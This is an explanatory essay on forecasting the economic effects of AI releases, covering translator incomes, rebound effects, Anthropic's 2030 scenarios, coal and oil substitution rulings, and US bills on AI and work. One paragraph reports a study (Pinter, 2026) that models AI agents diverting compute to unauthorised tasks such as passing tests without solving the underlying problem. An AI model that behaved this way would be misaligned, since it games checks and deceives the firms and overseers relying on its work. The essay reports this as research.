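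| | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words bought | 158 million | 250 million | 395 million |
| Change in translators' income | −6.47 | −5.00 | −2.68 |
| Clients' gain | +7.35 | +9.16 | +11.62 |
| Cost of extra errors | −1.58 | −2.50 | −3.95 |
| Balance | −0.70 | +1.66 | +4.99 |

The balance includes the translators' full loss, as if they found no other work. It excludes agencies and software companies on the assumption that their extra revenue only covers their costs.

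To find out which input matters most, an assessor can start from the middle column and change one input at a time:

| Input | Range tried | Change in translators' income | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity | 0.5 to 1.5 | −6.5 to −2.7 | −0.7 to +5.0 |
| Translators' share of revenue | 20% to 60% | −7.0 to −3.0 | −0.3 to +3.7 |
| New price per word | 5 cents to 3 cents | −5.0 throughout | −0.1 to +3.7 |
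| Cost of errors per word | 5 cents to 0.1 cents | −5.0 throughout | −8.3 to +3.9 |

The elasticity and translators' share of revenue affect the result for translators about equally, while the cost of errors has the largest effect on the balance. The cost of errors has the widest range because errors vary so much in frequency and harm. In the Seattle study, serious errors were seven times as common in machine translations as in professional ones for Somali, but no more common for Spanish. A mistake in a hotel description also does far less harm than one in a hospital discharge sheet.

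The most important figure for the balance describes a direct effect, which assessors already try to measure in an ordinary assessment. But the total damage from errors also depends on how many words people buy, and the same error rate causes two and a half times as much damage at an elasticity of 1.5 as at 0.5.

The model has the usual limits of partial equilibrium analysis. It also assumes that the elasticity stays constant throughout a 60 per cent price cut, although economists usually estimate elasticities from far smaller price changes.

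### Task-based models

To estimate effects on the whole economy, economists often treat jobs as bundles of tasks. They list the tasks that workers do, judge which ones AI could help with, estimate how often firms will actually use it for them, and multiply by the cost saving. The best-known example is Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that within ten years AI would affect about 4.6 per cent of tasks, weighted by their economic value, and would cut their cost by an average of 14.4 per cent:

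0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

One forecast is a rise of about 0.66 per cent in total factor productivity, or output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. Its estimates of cost savings came from early experiments with chatbots, so the forecast is now mainly of historical interest, but economists still use the method.

The multiplication relies on Hulten's theorem. In an efficient economy, a small cost saving on one activity raises total productivity by the saving multiplied by that activity's share of output. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use a version with four factors. In one of their examples for 2030, labour receives 60 per cent of income, AI can affect 30 per cent of tasks, workers and firms use it for 40 per cent of the work in those tasks, and each use cuts costs by 0.45 on a logarithmic scale:

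0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032

The exact solution is 0.029, so the shortcut works well here. It is less accurate for bigger changes. In the most extreme scenario, it gives a productivity gain of about 15 per cent, compared with 13.4 per cent from the full model.

The cost saving is the most uncertain of the four factors. A saving of 0.45 means a worker or machine gets 57 per cent more done for the same cost. Korinek and colleagues based their starting values on field trials and evidence from leading firms, but they note that an estimate based on conversations with Claude was 1.6, roughly a fivefold gain. Using 1.6 in the example would more than triple the result.

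The formula also doesn't show who gains. The total depends only on the cost saving, so it is the same whether AI helps a translator work faster or replaces the translator. An assessor who relied on the formula alone would miss most of what worries critics of narrow assessment. The formula is also difficult to apply to a single release, because the assessor has to count only the tasks that the new system can do and existing ones can't. If four translation systems are already available, a fifth may add almost no such tasks.

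### When every market adjusts

General equilibrium models can show who gains and who loses from AI. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) divides workers into three groups. The first includes translators, editors and routine coders, whom AI can replace. The second includes machine learning engineers, who help to build AI and can also work elsewhere. The third includes doctors and teachers, who neither build AI nor can be replaced by it.

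In this model, the price of AI anchors the wages of the workers it can replace. If a firm can buy AI that does the same work as a translator, it won't pay the translator more than the AI costs. As AI becomes more productive it gets cheaper, and the translator's wage falls with it. This happens even if the AI industry itself employs very few people. Meanwhile AI companies bid up the pay of people who can build AI, because other firms want them too. While firms are switching to AI, the ratio of the builders' wage to that of replaceable workers is

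(AΦ)^(1/α)

where A is the productivity of AI production, α is the share of its costs that goes to the builders, and Φ is a constant that depends on α.

Jackson and Kanik illustrate the model with three equally large groups whose work is equally important. In one version, the builders and the replaceable workers both help to produce AI, and each group receives half the cost of producing it. Firms start using AI when its productivity reaches 2, and by about 3.46 it has taken over all the replaceable work outside the AI industry. Between those two points, by their formulas, total output rises by 10 per cent, the builders' wage rises by 65 per cent and the third group's by 10 per cent, while the replaceable workers' wage falls by 45 per cent.

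The pay ratio between the two groups doesn't depend on how many workers are in each. Retraining translators as engineers would therefore help those who switched, but it wouldn't narrow the pay gap. If one company controlled AI, it would charge more and firms would adopt AI more slowly. Replaceable workers would then lose less, but the economy would also produce less.

These results depend heavily on treating AI and replaceable workers as perfect substitutes. Clients who need accurate Somali will still pay more for a human translator, at least for now. Jackson and Kanik also leave out the cost of retraining, the time people take to find jobs, and any new kinds of work that AI creates. The model indicates which groups gain and lose, but an assessor couldn't use it to predict when the losses will happen, because nobody can work out A from benchmark scores.

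The result can also reverse when AI makes workers more useful. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) simulates a 1 per cent fall in the price of imported AI in a typical Latin American economy, where about half of workers have informal jobs without legal protections. If AI substitutes for formal workers, demand for them falls and more people work informally. If AI complements them, formal employment, wages and investment all grow. The two cases differ only in the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can swap AI for workers.

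Market prices might affect how an AI system behaves. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents divert some of their computing capacity to an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. When agents divert more, workers have less AI capacity to use, so firms hire less and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining capacity more profitable, which discourages further diversion because the model assumes that agents care partly about profit. But diversion also raises the risk of a loss that hurts every firm, which makes authorised work less rewarding. The model can therefore settle at a low or a high level of diversion.

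In such a model, an assessor cannot cleanly separate direct risks from market effects. For example, if every firm spends more on checking its agents, wages rise and partly cancel the benefit. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central estimates implied little diversion for now. This is an inventive way to fill a gap in the data, but the evidence is weak, particularly because the AI models were estimating values for systems like themselves.

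### Rebound and life-cycle assessment

Environmental scientists have their own method for indirect effects. An ordinary life-cycle assessment adds up the energy, materials and emissions involved in making and using a product. A consequential life-cycle assessment asks how the totals would change because of a decision. Searchinger's ethanol calculation was of this kind. For a new AI system, the steps are:

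1. Define the decision and its counterfactual, such as releasing the system or leaving clients with existing ones.
2. List what changes, including work that the system replaces and extra use that a lower price encourages.
3. Work out which suppliers would respond. For extra electricity, this means the power stations that would run more, which may be dirtier than the grid's average.
4. Add up the differences.

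In *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (2025), Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford argue against assuming that making AI more efficient will reduce its total environmental impact, because cheaper computing encourages people to use more of it, which is known as a rebound effect. The economist William Stanley Jevons made the same observation about coal and steam engines in 1865.

In the invented translation market, rebound can turn an electricity saving into an increase. Suppose a translator's computer uses 160 watt-hours for every 1,000 words. An AI draft halves the translator's time, so the computer uses 80 watt-hours and the data centre adds 2. Electricity use per word falls by almost half, and an assessor who ignored rebound would predict that total use falls from 16 to 8.2 megawatt-hours a year. If the elasticity of demand is 0.5, total use falls only to 13 megawatt-hours. If it is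 1.5, total use doubles to 32. The saving disappears at an elasticity of about 0.73.

The answer also depends on what the displaced translators do. If they use their computers for other work, the electricity saving is smaller or zero. Assessors have to decide how far to follow these effects. They might count emissions from what clients buy with the money they save, but then they should also count what translators stop buying because they earn less. The amounts of electricity in this market are tiny, since 16 megawatt-hours would supply an American home for about 18 months. For data centres large enough to need new power stations, the choice of marginal supplier could affect the result more than everything else in the calculation.

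### Anthropic's three scenarios

Scenario modellers choose several consistent sets of values for the uncertain inputs and calculate the consequences of each, without trying to settle which set is correct. Korinek and colleagues do this for the US economy up to 2030 in a paper published by Anthropic in September 2026. They attach no probabilities to their three scenarios and say that these are not predictions.

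The model has two groups of workers. The cognitive group, about 62 per cent of employees, works in management, professional, sales and office jobs. Everyone else, such as electricians and care assistants, does work that AI doesn't affect directly. In each month of the simulation, AI takes over or assists with some cognitive tasks, and each task goes to labour or capital, whichever is cheaper. Cognitive wages adjust slowly, so employers lay people off. Those workers then look for new jobs, which are harder to get in the other group than in their own.

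All three scenarios start from the same readings for mid-2026. AI could affect 14 per cent of tasks, based on how people use Claude, and workers and firms used it for 10 per cent of the work in those tasks, based partly on surveys of firms. The 2030 values are assumptions:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
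| Share of the work in those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each automated one | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results for 2030** | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Cognitive workers' wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
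| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The scenarios also differ in how hard it is to change occupation. In the modest scenario, cognitive workers' searches for other kinds of job are 17 per cent as effective as searches in their own field, a figure that matches American data from the 2010s. In the extreme scenario, they are 4 per cent as effective, because so many people are looking at once.

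In the extreme scenario, the economy is growing by 15 per cent a year by 2030. Nearly 14 per cent of workers lose their jobs to AI, and fewer than half of them find new ones (Michigan Public, 2026). *程序员转行电工？* (葛, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, puts the losses at 13.5 per cent of the workforce, made up of 5.2 per cent who move to other kinds of work and 8.3 per cent who have yet to do so. Adding that 8.3 per cent to the normal unemployment rate gives roughly the 11.9 per cent in the table.

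Total labour income in this scenario is almost the same as it would have been without AI, while capital income is 81 per cent higher. Cognitive workers' combined pay falls by 31 per cent, and other workers gain nearly the same amount of money because they are now scarcer. Korinek and colleagues calculate that the government could restore cognitive workers' income by transferring about 9 per cent of GDP to them, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined. No government has made transfers of that size in response to a new technology.

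### How much the results depend on two assumptions

Korinek and colleagues reran the scenarios with different values for two inputs that are hard to estimate. The first is how readily the economy can add capital, such as computers and data centres. If capital is scarce, its owners can charge more and workers keep less. Under their original assumption, the average wage in the extreme scenario is 9.7 per cent higher than without AI. It is 9.2 per cent lower if the supply of capital responds a third as strongly, and 30.1 per cent higher if investors can add any amount at an unchanged return.

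The second is how quickly cognitive wages fall when demand for cognitive work drops. If wages adjust immediately, they end up 42 per cent lower than without AI, but only 2.6 per cent of cognitive workers are unemployed. If wages adjust very slowly, they stay slightly higher than without AI, but 24 per cent of cognitive workers are unemployed. An assessor could therefore correctly predict a large loss for cognitive workers and still be wrong about whether it would show up in pay or in jobs. Studies of AI's effects so far disagree on this question.

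Less capable AI can also harm workers more than its effect on GDP suggests. When Korinek and colleagues combined the substantial scenario's technology with the extreme scenario's disruption and scarce capital, GDP rose by 7.2 per cent but total labour income fell. Fully compensating cognitive workers would have taken 84 per cent of the extra GDP.

Brown (2026) notes in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* that the scenarios exclude recessions, financial turmoil, robots that could do physical work, and political resistance to data centres. They also leave out the lost spending that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe, which could cause further layoffs. Each of these could make the extreme case worse or prevent it. The model also gives everyone within a group the same wage, so a software engineer who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full pay.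 In practice, people who change occupation after losing a job often take a large pay cut.

According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model, some economists who reviewed a draft questioned whether the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all. Some saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one already understated the data. More than one thought that Korinek and colleagues might be underestimating how much AI could speed up technological progress, an effect that adds well under 1 per cent to productivity in all three scenarios.

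Anyone can enter other assumptions in the interactive version. Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults the model's questions. The median answers produced a GDP gain of 8.6 per cent in the model, close to the substantial scenario. About 30 per cent of respondents expected AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49 per cent expected it to at least halve the time. An AI company has an interest in how people see its economic effects, and publishing the inputs makes it easier for others to check whether that interest affected the results.

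The scenarios describe the combined effect of all AI, so they do not directly estimate the effect of one release. A developer could approximate this effect by running the model twice and changing only what its release would change, such as how soon firms start using AI for a particular task. The difference between the two runs would be the estimated effect.

### What an assessor can know, and when

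Some of the inputs are available before a release and others only years later. For the translation market, they are roughly:

| Input | When an assessor could estimate it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the AI system | Before release | The developer sets it |
| Error rate for each language | Before release | Tests on real documents |
| Time translators need to correct the output | Before release | A timed trial with professionals |
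| Cost of errors to readers | Roughly before release, better afterwards | Past incidents, then reports from users |
| Translators' share of revenue | Once agencies sign new contracts | Agencies' rates for post-editing |
| Price elasticity of demand | After some months of sales | Changes in price and volume |
| How quickly displaced translators find other work | After several years | Tax and payroll records |

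The most important market inputs therefore arrive late, but an assessor can still calculate the elasticity of demand at which translators would break even. In the invented market, it is 1.9. If a timed trial suggested that translators' share of revenue would fall only to 60 per cent, it would be 1.4. The assessor could then ask whether past falls in the price of translation had increased demand that much, which is simpler than estimating the elasticity itself.

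Early sales data could narrow the range. Suppose clients pay 4 cents a word in one region and 5 cents in a similar one, and those in the cheaper region buy 22 per cent more. The elasticity is then

ln(1.22) / ln(5/4) ≈ 0.9

But if chance differences between the regions could make volume in the cheaper region 5 per cent higher or lower, the estimate could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.1. This range is wide because the price difference is small, and it means total spending could either fall or rise. Demand may also respond more over several years, as clients find new uses for translation.

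A bigger problem is that a developer sees only its own sales. If these triple after a price cut, clients may be buying more translation or switching from DeepL or Google. If they are switching, the developer's own price elasticity would be much higher than the market's, and a forecast for translators based on it would be too optimistic. Figures from agencies that buy from several suppliers would help to separate new demand from switching.

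Some inputs are hard to estimate even for economists with national data. Korinek and colleagues based their starting figure for new human tasks on a long historical record, but they say nobody can precisely estimate how quickly workers displaced by AI will find new jobs, because AI hasn't yet displaced enough people.

### Checking a model afterwards

To check a model fairly, assessors need to record its inputs, ranges and results before the release. Otherwise they can adjust the inputs until the model matches what happened. They should also record a simple forecast, such as the recent trend in translators' rates continuing, because a complicated model that does no better isn't worth the extra work.

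The next step is to check each input separately, because errors can cancel. Suppose an assessor uses the middle column of the invented example to forecast that translators will earn $4 million a year after the release. The actual price is 5 cents a word instead of 4, clients buy 180 million words, and translators receive 35 per cent of the revenue, so they earn $3.15 million. About $0.5 million of the $0.85 million shortfall comes from their lower share. The other $0.35 million comes from weaker demand, since the figures imply an elasticity of about 0.85 instead of 1. The price error alone made no difference, because spending is the same at any price when the elasticity is 1.

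This breakdown assumes that nothing else changed the demand for translation. An assessor would need a comparison group, such as languages the system doesn't support, to find out whether demand would have fallen anyway.

Assessors can also test a model against past events. They could give it the prices and quality of machine translation in 2010 and see whether it predicts anything close to the 28,000 missing translator jobs that Llanos-Paredes and Frey estimated. People who know the outcome will find it hard to choose the inputs impartially, so this kind of test is more reliable for ruling out a bad model than for confirming a good one.

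Korinek and colleagues say that most of the differences between Anthropic's scenarios appear after 2027, so GDP and unemployment may not distinguish them for a while, particularly if there is a recession. The scenarios differ sooner in how much of the economy's work AI does. According to their formulas, this share would rise from 1.4 per cent in mid-2026 to about 1.9 per cent by mid-2027 in the modest scenario, 2.8 per cent in the substantial one and 4.5 per cent in the extreme one. The starting figure is uncertain. Korinek and colleagues set the share of affected work that people do with AI at 10 per cent partly by judgement, because surveys count the firms that use AI and not how much of their work it does. Better surveys of how much work AI does would help to show which scenario is closest well before the unemployment figures could.

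## Who should do the modelling and what it could change

A forecast of a release's market effects is worth making only if some plausible result would lead somebody to act differently. A developer can object that no result would, because if it holds back a translation system, translation agencies will buy a similar one from a rival and translators' rates will fall just as far. American energy agencies have used the same argument about coal and oil, and two federal appeals courts have examined it in detail.

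### The coal that other mines would replace

In 2010 the Bureau of Land Management, which manages federal land, was preparing to lease four coal tracts in Wyoming that would extend the life of two mines. Together the mines produced 230 million tons of coal a year, almost 20 per cent of American output. Burning that much releases about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, roughly 6 per cent of the country's 2008 emissions. The Bureau nevertheless concluded in its impact statement that refusing the leases would not reduce emissions, because other mines would supply the same amount of coal.

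In *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management*, Judge Briscoe (2017) rejected this "perfect substitution" assumption because the Bureau had no evidence that other mines could fill so large a gap at a comparable price. She also found that the assumption contradicted supply and demand, since the Bureau itself expected the replacement coal to cost more, and power companies burn less coal when it costs more. In a government forecast that the Bureau relied on elsewhere, a 52 per cent higher price cut coal use by 16 per cent.

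Those two figures imply a price elasticity of demand of about 0.4, which is enough for a rough estimate. When a supplier withholds some of a product, the price rises, buyers cut back and other suppliers expand until the gap closes. If e is the elasticity of demand and s is the elasticity of rivals' supply (the percentage increase in their output for a one per cent rise in price), the share of the withheld amount that nobody replaces is

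e / (e + s)

If s were 1.6, this share would be 0.4/2, or 20 per cent. Refusing the leases would then have prevented about 76 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, less whatever the replacement fuels emitted. Even if rivals replaced 95 per cent of the coal, the remaining 5 per cent would account for about 19 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. The share is zero only if buyers ignore the price or rivals can expand without limit at the same cost.

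The ruling had little practical effect. The court ordered a new analysis but left the leases in place, and companies were already mining three of the tracts. The Bureau also argued that it would have issued the leases even if it had found a difference in emissions. The court declined to consider this argument because the Bureau had not raised it earlier, but it suggests that a better estimate may not change the decision.

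### The oil that foreigners would not burn

The second case concerned Liberty, an offshore project in Alaska that its developer expected to produce about 120 million barrels of oil. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management calculated that drilling would lead to 64.6 million tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions and not drilling to 89.9 million. It said the difference arose because the replacement oil would come from countries with weaker environmental standards and travel farther.

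In *Center for Biological Diversity v. Bernhardt*, Judge Paez (2020) accepted the agency's general method of comparing an Alaskan oil project with the supplies that would replace it. But the agency's model held foreign oil consumption fixed, even though more oil from Alaska lowers the world price and leads foreign buyers to burn more. The agency said that it lacked reliable information on foreign consumption and that the effect would be negligible, without citing evidence for either claim. Paez wrote that an agency must estimate such an effect or explain thoroughly why it cannot, and that this kind of effect was foreseeable even if its size was not.

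The omission could have reversed the agency's ranking of the two options. Burning a barrel of oil releases about 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the 25.4 million tonnes separating the options is equivalent to burning 59 million barrels, or about half of Liberty's output. If demand and rival supply were equally sensitive to price, the formula above would also give half. Nobody could therefore tell from the agency's analysis whether its ranking was right. Paez noted that the agency could reject the project if the foreign emissions proved significant, so the missing estimate could have affected its decision. The court threw out the approval, partly for separate failings over polar bears.

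Both rulings predate *Seven County*, and courts now give agencies more freedom to decide which effects to study, but the economics still applies. An assessor who says that rivals will replace a product is also making a forecast, and should have to support it like any other.

### How far ahead a model is

AI differs from coal in one way that supports the developer's objection. A mine that expands usually has to dig deeper or haul coal farther, so its costs rise. A developer that already has an equivalent model can serve more customers at almost the same cost as long as it has enough chips. In the formula, s is then very large and almost everything is replaced. But before any rival has an equivalent model, nobody can supply the new capability at any price. The main question for AI is therefore how long rivals take to develop one.

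Suppose a release would cost translators H a year if nothing similar existed, r is the share of that loss that rivals' existing products would cause anyway, and L is the number of months before a rival catches up. Holding the system back for good would then avoid a loss of about

H × (1 − r) × L/12

With H at $20 million, a system that is two months ahead and mostly duplicates what clients can already buy (r = 0.9) gives about $0.3 million. A system that is a year ahead and does much that no other system can (r = 0.2) gives $16 million. The objection is therefore nearly right for the fifth translation system on the market and much weaker for the first. Holding back a system might also lengthen L, because rivals learn from products they can see.

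The best early evidence on r comes from *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), which examined three model releases in early 2025 using daily data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can choose among hundreds of models. Use of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose as use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell, while use of rival companies' models showed no obvious change. Two Google releases, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gained users quickly without visibly taking them from any competitor. Popular apps also used several models at once.

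On this evidence, customers did not treat rival models as interchangeable, and two of the three releases seem to have created new use. If Anthropic had held back Claude 3.7, many customers would probably have kept using Claude 3.5. But use of OpenRouter grew from about 50 billion to over 250 billion tokens (small units of text) a day in three months, so a rival whose use stayed level may have lost customers it would otherwise have gained. The data also leave out ChatGPT's own app, which had far more users, and they are old for this market. For translators, the relevant comparison is between a new model and whatever an agency would otherwise use to draft translations, which could be an older model or a dedicated translation product.

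A more recent event could provide better evidence. In June 2026, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, and the government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. Customers' records from that period would show how much of their work went to other suppliers, how much went to older models and how much they stopped doing.

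### Who could make the estimate

Four kinds of organisation could do the modelling, and none has everything it would need:

| Organisation | Data it holds | Incentives | Decisions it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Price, test results, planned capacity, usage records | Profits from wide adoption and bears little of others' losses | Release date, price, access, advance warning |
| Regulator of a whole class of systems | Whatever the law lets it demand from every supplier | Fears blame for visible harm, and faces pressure from industry | Conditions or limits for all suppliers at once |
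| Parliamentary office | Public data, expert advice, what firms volunteer | Needs the trust of all parties | None, but it advises those who set taxes and benefits |
| Statistical agency | Surveys, payroll and tax records | Values accuracy over speed | None, but its figures can trigger benefits |

A developer can make the earliest estimate because it knows its system's price and capabilities before anyone else. It also has the most reason to choose a high r. A sensible compromise would be for developers to supply the inputs and someone else to do the modelling. The Workforce Transparency Act, introduced by Senator Mark Warner, could provide some of those inputs. According to American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*, AI companies could send the Department of Labor summaries of how customers use their systems for broad kinds of task, including translation, and the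 department would publish them. Participation would be voluntary, and agencies could not hold a refusal against a company. Companies whose figures look worst would have the least reason to take part.

The objection about rivals is much weaker against a regulator. The ten translation releases in the invented example cost translators about $191 million a year. A single developer controls only its own part of that loss, but a regulator could act on all of it. The June export controls are evidence that a government can restrict leading suppliers. It has less power over foreign suppliers and almost none over models that people have already downloaded. Expertise is another difficulty. Paez refused to defer to the oil agency's judgement partly because the economics of greenhouse gases lay outside its field, and wages would likewise be outside the field of an AI safety regulator staffed by engineers.

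A parliamentary office would have less power but a broader remit. The obvious model is the Office of Technology Assessment, which lost its funding in 1995. Reviving it would take less legislation than starting afresh because, according to the Congressional Research Service, Congress never repealed the law that created it. Members could restore its budget and reappoint its board and advisory council. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the final spending act left the money out. Congress instead built up its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office. That agency produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, then planned to increase the staff of a new science and technology unit from 49 to 140. About 20 years after the Office of Technology Assessment closed, Sadowski and Guston found in *Technology Assessment in the USA* that assessment was scattered across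 the audit agency, the Federal Trade Commission, the National Academies, universities and think tanks, with nobody coordinating the topics or methods. They also doubted that such a divided Congress could agree on a shared office.

Statistical agencies act last, because they can measure an effect only after it has happened, but every other estimate depends on their data. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) reports that at a Senate hearing in July 2026, the labour researcher Liya Palagashvili proposed linking firms' survey answers on AI to their actual hiring and wages, and adding workers' occupations to the wage records that employers already file. Palagashvili also asked for a prompt measure of new one-person businesses. That measure could matter most for translators, many of whom are freelancers and don't appear in payroll data.

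### The economists' letter and the bills in Congress

On 13 July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a four-sentence statement called "We Must Act Now". Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham as the organisers. The signatories warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, with risks including large job losses and opportunities including major gains in living standards. According to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), they asked leaders to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI towards complementing people.

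Within two days nearly 2,000 people had signed, and Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) lists names from the left and the right, including Paul Krugman and Tyler Cowen. The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, according to Fortune (2026). Such a wide range of people could agree partly because the statement names no particular policy. It includes no request for market forecasts before a release and does not specify who should do the research. It is good evidence that leading economists take the possible effects seriously, but it is little help in choosing among the four organisations.

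Bills in Congress are more specific, and most concern measurement or training. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counted six bills on the subject between March 2025 and March 2026. Two of them would produce data that an assessor could use:

- The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner, would require public companies, federal agencies and some private firms to report every quarter on layoffs, hiring, unfilled positions and retraining connected with AI. Three House members introduced a version in June 2026.
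- The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, from Senators Jim Banks and John Hickenlooper, would add questions on AI to federal surveys, set up a research hub in the Department of Labor and pay for forecasts of the occupations most sensitive to AI. It would authorise about $53.5 million over five years.

Neither had become law by early December 2026. A third proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, also covers layoffs and federal monitoring of the labour market. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released it in June as a 269-page discussion draft. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* notes that most of the debate has been about its plan to override state AI laws.

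Some states have moved sooner by changing the notices that employers must file before mass layoffs. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, reports that New York began asking employers in 2025 whether AI was a reason for the layoffs. In the following year, no notice cited it. Connecticut's version took effect in October 2026, and California's will follow in July 2027, with a quarterly public summary of jobs lost to technology.

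The New York result is hard to believe as a measure of AI's effect. Giella quotes figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas showing that employers nationally cited AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21 per cent of the total. A company may like to tell investors that AI is making it efficient but prefer not to tell a state labour department that AI is replacing its staff. GovAI doubts that anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. Even honest notices would miss most of the effects that economists have found, because they do not cover graduates who were never hired or freelancers who stopped getting work from an agency. The Clarity Act's question about unfilled positions would catch some of these cases, though firms would still have to judge why they left a post empty.

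### Decisions other than release

A forecast could inform decisions besides whether to refuse a release. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) groups policies on AI and work into "brakes, steers, buffers, and shifts", and many of the most useful choices fall in the last three groups.

Launching more slowly is the nearest alternative to refusing to launch. A developer that delays a launch by six months when a rival is two months behind gives translators only about two more months. But introducing one group of languages at a time also provides data on demand and pay from the early groups before the later ones arrive.

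A developer setting a price needs a good estimate of elasticity, because a wrong one could lead it to lower workers' incomes when it means to raise them. In the invented translation market, suppose translators keep 40 per cent of revenue and the price is 5 cents a word instead of 4. At an elasticity of 0.5, the higher price raises translators' income from $2.5 million to $2.8 million a year. At 1.5, it cuts their income from $6.3 million to $5.7 million, because clients buy so much less. In either case, rivals that charge 4 cents could take the sales.

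Warning affected workers avoids that problem, because a warning is still useful if a rival releases a similar system. If rivals will soon offer the same service, the case for a warning is stronger, since the change will come whoever sells the service and the warning will be more accurate. A developer could tell agencies, unions and universities some months ahead which languages its next system handles well and how much correction its output needed in trials. This would reveal some commercial information, which is probably why few developers would volunteer it.

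A tax can apply to every supplier in a market, so customers switching suppliers would undermine it less than they would undermine one company's restraint. In September 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced a bill that would make the AI industry pay for an "AI Horizon Fund" to support training and displaced workers. *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), a collection of endorsements from the Office of Senator Mark Kelly, includes statements from the Teamsters and a former commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Google has endorsed a separate set of bipartisan workforce bills, some of which expand training. Training bills cost AI developers less than an industry levy would, so a developer's endorsement of them is weak evidence about which policy is best. To set the size of a levy, legislators would need an estimate of total losses, but not of any single model's share.

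Some help for workers does not need a forecast. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about the pace of job losses does not justify delaying policies that would help workers now. The argument is convincing for cheap measures that would be useful anyway, such as better wage records, but less so for expensive programmes whose right size depends on how many people lose work.

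Insurance that pays out automatically can handle that uncertainty. On 23 October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden proposed extending unemployment benefits from 26 weeks to 52 whenever unemployment rises sharply, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. Officials would not have to decide whether AI caused the rise, but a forecast could still help them estimate how much money to have ready. Anthropic's three scenarios for 2030 add 0.1, 0.8 and 8.1 percentage points to unemployment, or about 170,000, 1.4 million and 13.8 million people in a labour force of 170 million. If each person drew all 26 extra weeks at $450 a week, the cost would be about $2 billion, $16 billion or $161 billion, though the smallest rise might never trigger the payments.

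With a range that wide, a scheme that can expand quickly makes more sense than a fixed budget. But the same scheme would do little for the people in the translation example. American unemployment insurance generally excludes the self-employed, so a freelancer whose rate fell from 10 cents a word to 6 would receive nothing, however accurate the forecast.
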